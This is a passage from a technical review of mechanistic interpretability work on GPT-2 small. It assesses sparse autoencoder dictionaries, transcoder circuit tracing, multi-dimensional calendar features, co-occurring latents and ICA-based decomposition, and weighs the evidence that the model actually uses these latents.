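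None of the dictionaries comes close to DAS. OpenAI's match the coordinates, but their score of 73 is probably not much better than copying Tokyo's whole vector would achieve. Copying everything would nearly always change the country, and would keep the right continent whenever the two cities share one. If 46% of the pairs do, this would score 73. The trained mask for the coordinates copied 89% of them, so that baseline may also involve almost no separation of country from continent.

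DAS scores about 95 through the first seven layers, so the stream contains separate linear subspaces for country and continent, and the problem isn't that GPT-2 mixes the two facts inseparably. The DAS score drops in later layers because the information moves away from the city's token. DAS was trained on the correct answers, but so were the masks that selected the latents.

The dictionaries may instead have latents for whole cities, like the "Tokyo" and "Paris" latents that Leask and colleagues swapped. A mask can copy all of a "Tokyo" latent or none of it, but not part of it. GPT-2 could still use such a latent, so the test is evidence only against latents for these two variables.

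Bloom's scores may also be too low because Chaudhary and Geiger may have used his dictionaries at the wrong positions. They changed the stream after each block, whereas Bloom trained on the stream before it, and they don't explain how they lined the two up. Something clearly went wrong after block 10, where the squared error for Bloom's dictionary is 533,000, eleven times the squared length of a typical vector. The matching dictionary, Bloom's layer 11, explains 93.3% of the variance. With a typical vector length of about 220, its squared error should be roughly 3,200, close to the 3,300 or so for OpenAI's dictionary at this position. Using a dictionary from the wrong position is one possible cause. The errors after blocks 1 and 5 are much smaller, but the same mistake could have affected them.

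One Apollo result is also puzzling. When the researchers used the reconstruction after block 1 from the dictionary trained with downstream reconstruction, without copying any latents, GPT-2 named the right country only 1% of the time. But when they copied latents from another city, it named that city's country 86% of the time. The ranking of Bloom's and Apollo's dictionaries is therefore uncertain, but the large gap between OpenAI's dictionaries and DAS is better supported.

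### A latent that predicts failure without causing it

In the indirect object identification task, a sentence introduces two people and one of them gives something to the other, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with the recipient's name, "Mary".

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026), Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for latents that distinguish GPT-2's failures on this task from its successes. They generated 300 prompts from 29 names, eight objects, eight places and four sentence templates. GPT-2 got 239 right and 61 wrong. For each prompt, they averaged the activation of each of the 24,576 latents in Bloom's layer 8 dictionary over the last three tokens.

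They then compared the two groups using Cohen's d, the difference between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation. After a strict correction for testing so many latents, 146 differed significantly. Latent 17491 differed most (d = 2.93), with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Neuronpedia labels it as relating to cryptographic keys.

The latent was responding to one of the eight objects, "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with this object and on only 19 of the other 255. An appealing explanation is that the word activates a concept from cryptography, which then interferes with choosing the name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried three controls before accepting it:

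- **Removal.** They subtracted the latent's contribution at every token of the 45 prompts. Accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.
- **Prediction without a dictionary.** A classifier predicted failures from the raw stream with an AUROC of 0.929. The 100 strongest latents gave 0.927, and latent 17491 alone gave 0.839.
- **New prompts.** They generated five sets of prompts with different random seeds. GPT-2 failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" prompts in every set, but latent 17491 was the strongest predictor in only one.

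The removal result is evidence against the simple causal account, but it doesn't rule out a cause spread over several latents or located in an earlier layer. The change of top latent is weaker evidence than it seems, because the leading latents were almost tied in the original set. Latents 7536 and 19149, which each came first in at least one other set, had d values of 2.90 and 2.89 there. The leading latents probably respond to the same prompts, so removing only one would leave the others in place.

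Another possible explanation is how the researchers scored the answers. They counted a trial as correct only if the first word GPT-2 wrote was the right name. GPT-2 could easily continue "gave the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the house", and fail the trial even if it had tracked both names perfectly. The last three tokens would also usually include the object, so the comparison was bound to favour latents for particular objects.

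Without the "keys" prompts, only five latents differed significantly, and the largest d was about 1.40. The audit therefore found an important flaw in the test set, but no latent that explains how GPT-2 chooses the name. The classifier comparison also shows that predicting failures on this task doesn't require a dictionary. The latents helped the researchers notice which word was responsible, although counting failures by object would have revealed it too.

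### Matching directions that never fire

Some studies look for a known feature by comparing its direction with the dictionary's decoder directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests whether a latent that matches well also works as a detector. The comparison usually ignores the sign of the cosine, which can cause mistakes. Suppose two features point in opposite directions, d and −d, and the dictionary has a latent only for d. The latent counts as a perfect match for both features. But when the feature at −d is present, the encoder's value is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Removing the latent then has no effect, although adding a negative multiple of its direction can still steer the model towards the feature.

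Bal first matched latents to features by direction in a toy model, where the directions of the 22 well-represented features were known. In a badly trained dictionary, 17 of the matched latents were inert, meaning they never fired when their feature was present, compared with two in a well-trained dictionary. Bal then looked for latents matching 83 handwritten concepts in one layer of Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched latents was inert. With so few matches, the true share of matched latents that are inert could be anywhere from under 1% to more than half, so the experiment is more useful as a warning about matching by direction than as an estimate for Bloom's suite.

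### Tracing circuits through latents

To claim that GPT-2 computes with latents, researchers have to show how some latents produce others. Ge and colleagues traced such chains, or circuits, using dictionaries for the token embeddings and each attention layer's output, and transcoders for the MLPs, rather than residual-stream dictionaries. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. With these tools, they could write the residual stream as a sum of latents, each from a known part of the model, plus error terms.

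The contribution of an earlier latent to a later one in a transcoder is then

activation of the earlier latent × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder direction)

If the earlier latent has an activation of 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the latent adds 1.5 to the later latent's input. The dot product comes from the weights, so it is the same for every text. Contributions that pass through attention also depend on where each head attends. The researchers hold the attention pattern fixed, then explain the pattern separately in terms of pairs of latents.

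The method for finding the circuit behind an output scores each latent by multiplying its activation by the output's gradient with respect to that activation, then discards latents with low scores. It discards them during the backward pass, so a latent gets no credit for effects that pass through latents already discarded. On 20 indirect-object prompts, pruning during the backward pass recovered more of the output than pruning after it did for circuits of the same size.

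A latent in the output of attention layer 1 fires inside square brackets, and more strongly when they are nested. An opening-bracket latent from the first MLP raises its activation, and a closing-bracket latent lowers it. In the sequence "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", the opening-bracket latent supplies 102.6% of the activation at "2" and 314.2% at "3". The other contributions at "3" therefore total −214.2%, as you would expect just after a bracket has closed. Most of the opening-bracket contribution passes through a single attention head.

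In a sentence that contains "WebM" twice, a latent on the second "Web" promotes "M". An attention head copies the information about "M" from the first "M". It attends there because a latent for "Web" on the current token matches one for "the previous token was Web" on the first "M". One "M" latent from the first MLP supplies 35.0% of the activation of the latent that promotes "M", and seven others together supply another 33.0%.

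**Indirect objects.** Earlier research had already identified the attention heads involved in this task, and the latents led Ge and colleagues to the same ones:

| Type of latent | What it does | Heads (layer.head) |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding | Records what the previous token was | 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 |
| Induction | Recalls what followed an earlier use of the name | 5.5, 6.9 |
| Association | Looks for the right kind of earlier entity | 7.3, 7.6, 8.10 |
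| Name mover | Copies the name to the end | 9.6, 9.9 |

The latents also showed that GPT-2 seems to find the right name in different ways depending on the order of the names, which wasn't visible from the heads alone because the same heads do the copying in both cases. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the answer, "Mary", comes after "and". A "consecutive entity" latent marks "Mary". At the second "John", the model retrieves the information that "and" followed the first "John", and at the final "to" it looks for the entity after "and". This method would find the wrong person if the sentence started with "When Mary and John". In that case, GPT-2 seems to use a different latent, which marks the first mention of an important name.

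This is the best evidence here that GPT-2 uses the latents in its computation, particularly because the circuit matches heads that other researchers found by a different method. But Ge and colleagues call their account of the two word orders non-rigorous, and warn that their circuits apply to specific inputs. They also calculate contributions without changing anything in a forward pass, which they consider an advantage because other parts of a model can compensate when one part is removed. Someone could still test their account by subtracting the "consecutive entity" latent. If their account is right, this should hurt GPT-2's performance when the answer comes after "and" and do little harm when it comes before.

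The circuits also leave out whatever the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. The transcoders explain between 73% and 94% of the variance in the MLP outputs, and the attention dictionaries between 69% and 92%. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the error terms help the model's performance, but they discard them before tracing because nobody can interpret them, so the circuits describe a simplified version of GPT-2.

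### How to weigh the mixed results

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose latents. Gao and colleagues used gradients to find the profanity latent, and Ge and colleagues used them to build circuits, so both were looking for latents that affect an output. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose latent 17491 by correlation, and it failed when they tested it by removing it, as one would expect from the work of Guo and colleagues.

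The choice of latents doesn't explain the city results, however, because the masks were trained directly on the effects of copying latents and still couldn't separate country from continent. The test shows a limit of the dictionaries, at least for this pair of facts. A successful clamp is weaker evidence about a dictionary as a whole, because the researcher can search 131,072 latents for one that works.

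Work on larger models gives further reason for caution. SAEBench, a 2025 reassessment that includes Gemma 2 2B, compared more than 200 dictionaries. According to Bal's summary, better scores on the usual proxy metrics didn't reliably lead to better practical performance. Guo and colleagues also cite three studies from 2025 and one from 2026 that found that evidence from a latent's activations rarely agrees with evidence from its effects on the output.

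None of the experiments on GPT-2 establishes all three claims for a single latent in Bloom's or OpenAI's residual-stream dictionaries. To establish them, a researcher could start from a specific output and rank the active latents by gradient times activation. The researcher could then subtract the best candidate's contribution from the original stream to see whether the output changes as predicted, and subtract those of other latents that fire on the same tokens to see whether the effect is specific to that candidate. Showing that GPT-2's computation runs through the latent would also require finding which earlier components write its direction and which later ones read it.

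## What do the dictionaries miss?

If wider dictionaries reconstruct the residual stream better, a wide enough one might be expected to reconstruct it completely. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the errors of their top-k dictionaries, and the curves don't lead there. The simplest candidate was a power law, error = αn^β, where n is the number of latents and β is negative, so the error approaches zero as n grows. The fit was substantially better with a constant added:

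error = αn^β + e

The constant e is the irreducible error, which remains however wide the dictionary is.

The scaling law in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" includes a constant for error that remains however many latents are added, which the researchers hadn't expected to need. A language model's loss has a floor because nobody can predict text perfectly, but an autoencoder is given the vector it has to reproduce, and with unlimited latents it could have one for every possible vector. The researchers don't fully understand the constant. They hypothesize that the stream mixes components with different amounts of structure, and that the error on less structured ones falls more slowly as latents are added. At the extreme, part of the stream could be plain noise.

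To test how dictionaries cope with noise, some were trained on random 768-dimensional vectors from a normal distribution, with k = 32. The exponent β was about −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2 small's activations. The table shows what those exponents imply if there is no constant term.

| Latents multiplied by | Error left at β = −0.26 | Error left at β = −0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
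| 4 | 70% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 16% | 76% |

The last row roughly covers the range from their narrowest research dictionary for GPT-2 to their widest. Over that range, the error on pure noise would fall by only a quarter, so it could easily look constant in a fitted curve. The "irreducible" error may therefore just be error that would take an absurdly wide dictionary to reduce substantially.

The constant can be large. In their formula for GPT-4, it is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k), which gives 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.18 at k = 128. On this fit, a dictionary with 32 active latents per token could explain at most about 80% of the variance of GPT-4's activations. This limit is an extrapolation and doesn't transfer to GPT-2 small.

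Bloom's series of eight widths at layer 8 seems to bend in the same way, but undertraining could produce the same bend, so the series doesn't confirm that there is a floor. Under a pure power law, every doubling of width would cut the error by the same percentage, but in his series the cut shrinks from 18% to 6%. He trained all eight dictionaries with the same settings. If the number of tokens needed grows as n^0.6, as OpenAI found for its own dictionaries, the widest needed about 18 times as many as the narrowest.

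The part of the stream that the dictionaries miss may be noise, with nothing in it to find, but Gao and colleagues also suggest that the stream may contain other kinds of structure. If the missed part is structure that a short sum of directions describes badly, another method might recover it.

### Encoded or explained?

A dictionary can reconstruct the stream with low error even if nobody understands its latents. Gao and colleagues tested reconstruction and understanding together at layer 8. They used N2G token patterns to predict the latents' activations, decoded those predictions, and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result.

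Before decoding, they multiplied each latent's predictions by a single factor, E[sa]/E[s²], where s is the predicted activation, a is the real one and E is an average over training tokens. False matches lower this factor, which shrinks all of the latent's predictions. Suppose the patterns predict an activation of 3 on three tokens, where the real activations are 2, 4 and 0. The factor is (6 + 12 + 0)/(9 + 9 + 9) = 2/3, so all three predictions become 2. This lowers the squared error from 11 to 8, while predicting 0 on every token would give 20. But the false match on the third token has also moved the prediction on the second further from its real value of 4. Missed firings add to the error too, and they matter more for latents that fire often.

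The patterns did better than explanations based on pairs of adjacent tokens, but that is a weak baseline for a vector that includes the outputs of nine blocks. Gao and colleagues plotted the losses but didn't convert them into a share of the model explained.

Dictionaries with a smaller k also do better on the test, while ordinary reconstruction generally improves with a larger k, so the dictionary that encodes the most isn't the one people can explain best.

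The test is the most direct measure so far of how much of GPT-2 small the latents explain, but it probably underestimates this because N2G can't express complicated patterns. English explanations could express more, but a language model would then have to predict every latent on every token. For a dictionary of Bloom's width, one 128-token passage would require 24,576 × 128, or about 3.1 million, predictions. Detection and fuzzing, later scoring methods that need less compute, don't solve this problem because they test where a latent fires, not how strongly.

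### Days of the week in a circle

Some structure survives in the reconstruction but doesn't belong to any one latent. A wide dictionary may have a latent for each day of the week, but their labels wouldn't show that GPT-2 places Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found this order in the directions of the latents in Bloom's dictionaries.

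They were looking for features that need more than one dimension. A two-dimensional feature doesn't count if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into simpler parts. Those parts must either be independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names, or never occur together, as with dog breeds that each have their own axis.

A circle of weekdays fails both conditions. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates depend on each other. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, a day with a horizontal coordinate of 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0, and a day with a horizontal coordinate of 0.62 must have a vertical coordinate of 0.78 or −0.78. The days also don't split into groups with separate axes, because a straight line can pass through at most two of them.

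The sparsity penalty favours representing such a circle with a series of latents that point in different directions around its plane. Two latents could span the plane, but both would often have to fire at once, which would increase the penalty. Neighbouring days on an evenly spaced circle are 51 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.62, so a search for similar decoder directions should find the whole set of latents.

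Engels and colleagues carried out that search in four steps:

1. They sorted the decoder directions into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity.
2. For each cluster, they reconstructed the stream with only the latents in that cluster, leaving out tokens on which none of them fired.
3. They found the principal components of these reconstructions (the directions of greatest variance) and plotted them two at a time.
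4. They scored each plot on two measures. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that one axis gives about the other, whichever way the plot is rotated.

A good candidate for a multi-dimensional feature has a low mixture index and a high separability index. At layer 7, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a circle. The circles appear in the second and third principal components. The first component is the overall strength of the signal, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

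The researchers picked out these three clusters by eye, then checked how they ranked among all 1,000. One way of combining the two scores ranked the days 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Another ranked them 8th, 105th and 12th. The days and years are strong candidates on either ranking, but the case for the months depends more on how the scores are combined.

All of this evidence is about geometry. Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

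| | Weekday questions right, of 49 | Month questions right, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so the researchers intervened on the two larger models. They moved the starting day or month to another point on its circle and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. In one layer of Mistral, a circle found by clustering a dictionary's directions worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations.

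Mistral and Llama therefore use the circles to answer these questions, while GPT-2 small has not been shown to use them at all. Even the circular shape is now in dispute, as the title of *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) indicates. The paper re-examines how the weekdays are represented in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model.

Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features. There may not be many, most may have more than two dimensions, or the clustering may be too weak to find them.

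### A timeline at layer 8

In *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, Leask, Bussmann and Nanda looked for similar patterns in Bloom's layer 8 dictionaries, which come in eight widths. The widest has ten weekday latents, one for each day of the week and three that fire on all seven days.

Years split less neatly into separate latents, and only the widest dictionaries have more than a few latents for single years. Most year latents fire on a range of years, or on a pattern such as the beginnings and ends of decades. The researchers plotted the first two principal components of all the year latents, including those for several years, and found that the years ran in order around the centre. A latent's angle corresponded to its date, and its distance from the centre corresponded to how specific it was to particular years.

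They then projected latents unrelated to calendar years onto the same plane. These were much closer to the centre, but their angles still roughly followed history. A latent for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which came before one for Donald Trump. The order has obvious mistakes, with "medieval" and "fascism" at about the same date and "knight" much earlier. The researchers also labelled only latents that a person could assign to a period, so the plot doesn't show how well the angle would date an arbitrary latent.

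No single latent matches this timeline, and neither does any principal component of the full set of decoder directions. Someone could read every label in the dictionary without learning that the timeline exists. But the experiment only compares directions, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 reads dates from this plane.

An automatic search recovered the cluster of single-year latents but missed the weekdays and months, which Engels and colleagues had found at the neighbouring layer with a different clustering method. Most of the clusters it found had principal components that nobody could interpret. The researchers had spent little time refining the search, so its results are weak evidence of how common such structure is.

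### Latents that fire together

Latents can also form a group by being active at the same time, even if their directions aren't similar. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (December 2024), Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom searched for such groups in layers 0 and 8 of GPT-2 small and in Gemma 2 2B.

Many pairs of latents fired on the same token less often than they would if they were independent, and a few did so far more often. For example, two independent latents that each fire on one token in 500 should coincide about eight times in 2 million tokens. The counts exclude GPT-2 activations below 1.5 to reduce noise.

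To keep very dense latents from dominating, the researchers converted the counts to Jaccard similarities, the measure that Balcells and colleagues used between layers. They then linked latents in a graph and removed the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 members. Most latents ended up with no links. For the remaining groups, the researchers collected texts that activated their latents and plotted the combinations of activations.

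Some groups of latents seem to represent a meaning together. At layer 0 of GPT-2, one latent identifies the day of the week and another indicates whether the token begins with a space. At layer 8, a group of latents appears to track a token's position within a web address. The clearest example involving quantity comes from Gemma, where one latent fires on "some of" and another on "all of". Both fire on phrases in between, and the second becomes stronger relative to the first as the phrase moves from "many of" towards "almost all of". Correct labels for the two individual latents would not include "many of".

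Other groups of latents reflect ambiguity. One group at layer 8 of GPT-2 has latents for different senses of "how", as in "how are you?" and "you don't realise how tough this is", and several of them fire when the sense is unclear. Clarke and colleagues suggest that such groups could help measure a model's uncertainty about what a word means.

Nobody has a reliable way to tell the two kinds apart automatically. A comment on *Broken latents*, a related post about co-occurrence, proposes using the shape of the graph, since composition might produce a hub with spokes. The web-address group looks compositional but doesn't have that shape.

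In wider dictionaries, the groups become smaller and rarer. Clarke and colleagues find this reassuring because readers can then interpret more latents separately. A less reassuring possibility is that a wide dictionary has replaced the separate latents for "Monday" and "initial space" with a single latent for both, as in the coloured-shapes example that motivated meta-SAEs. The two latents would then no longer fire together, but only because the combined latent hides the composition.

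### Subspaces and independent components

If some features occupy planes or larger subspaces, one can look for the subspaces directly. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) does this for GPT-2 small. To interpret a subspace, it projects a residual stream vector onto the subspace and finds other tokens whose vectors have similar projections. After the fifth block, one subspace mostly groups tokens by the current word and another by the previous word or two. The meaning then depends on where a vector's projection lies within the subspace, so a single label per subspace would no longer be enough. For "license", finding enough examples in the current-word subspace required including less similar vectors, probably because that subspace also encodes other information.

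ICA Lens keeps single directions but finds them without training an autoencoder. Neuronpedia dates its release for GPT-2 small to November 2026, and Liu and Han had described the method in June. For each layer, they take a million residual stream vectors and proceed as follows:

1. They scale every vector to length one, so that a few very long ones don't dominate.
2. They subtract the average and rescale the data until it has the same variance in every direction.
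3. They rotate the axes until the scores along them are as far from a normal distribution as possible.

The third step looks for selective directions, along which activations are near zero on most tokens and very large on a few. Such activations are not normally distributed, whereas a mixture of many unrelated signals tends towards a normal distribution. Activations along the decoder directions of public SAEs are also less normal than those along random directions, although the SAEs weren't trained for this, and activations along the ICA directions are even less normal.

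ICA finds at most 768 components per layer. Each has a positive and a negative side, which can mean different things. Annotators labelled 44 of 50 randomly sampled GPT-2 small components with high confidence, based on the side with the strongest activation. They then tested the labels on pairs of sentences. One component at layer 10, labelled as gaming language, scored 16.4 on "by" in a sentence about healers "overwhelmed by the damage", and −0.3 in a sentence of the same form about a manager and a team. This is encouraging, but Liu and Han didn't audit SAE latents the same way, so the 44 out of 50 doesn't show that ICA components are easier to interpret.

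Liu and Han compared ICA with public SAEs on tests from SAEBench. ICA was competitive with the SAEs at predicting properties of a text from a few units. In a second test, they removed the units most associated with one topic and checked whether a classifier for that topic degraded more than classifiers for other topics. ICA did better when they removed a small or moderate number of units, but SAEs matched or beat it when they removed more. According to a 2026 audit they cite, this second test is sensitive to its settings.

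The two methods overlap only partly. The table shows the audited GPT-2 components with the lowest, median and highest similarity to any latent in a public SAE at the same layer.

| ICA component | Label | Closest latent's cosine | Does that latent fire on the component's top example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, 395 | Water, removed | 0.10 | No |
| Layer 0, 192 | After | 0.44 | Yes, more strongly than any other latent |
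| Layer 10, 142 | Conditional repetition | 0.75 | Yes, 14th most strongly |

A cosine of 0.10 is no better than chance with so many latents to choose from, so no single latent corresponds to the first component, though a combination of latents might still represent it. The label of the matching latent in the third row is doubtful. Neuronpedia describes that latent as responding to numbers and symbols in mathematics or code, but it also fires on repetitive text that is neither mathematics nor code.

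Variance explained doesn't show which method covers more, because ICA with all 768 components is just a change of axes and reproduces the scaled vector exactly. In ICA, nearly every component has a nonzero score on every token, whereas an SAE uses only a few dozen latents. But 768 components can't match the detail of a dictionary with separate latents for "talk" as a noun and "talk" at the start of a sentence. Liu and Han present ICA as a first look that takes little compute and complements SAEs rather than replacing them.

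### Transcoders

Neither SAEs nor ICA components for the residual stream describe how a block turns one state into the next. Transcoders describe the MLP's part of this change. They are sparse replacements for MLPs, and Ge and colleagues used them to trace circuits.

An SAE latent at an MLP's output usually depends on a very large number of the MLP's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing it back produces either an enormous circuit or one that holds only for a particular input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this problem by using transcoders, with which the weights alone determine part of each connection.

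Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders performed at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness to the model and interpretability. The researchers also used transcoders to study how GPT-2 small handles "greater than", the comparison required to complete a span of years with an end year later than the start.

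But transcoders cover a different part of the model. The final residual stream is a sum of 26 terms: two embeddings, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. A full set of transcoders accounts for only the 12 MLP outputs, and the rest require other tools, such as those Ge and colleagues added for attention. Transcoders also leave errors, which can't be compared directly with those of Bloom's dictionaries because the targets differ. They are also harder to use in practice, since Neuronpedia lists no transcoder releases for GPT-2 small.

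Neither ICA nor transcoders have been shown to explain more of GPT-2 small than the residual-stream dictionaries do. A fair comparison would replace each unit's activations with those predicted from its explanation and measure the resulting loss on the same text, as Gao and colleagues did at layer 8. For transcoders, it would also need to report how much of the model was left unchanged, because replacing only the MLPs could give a better loss simply because less was replaced.
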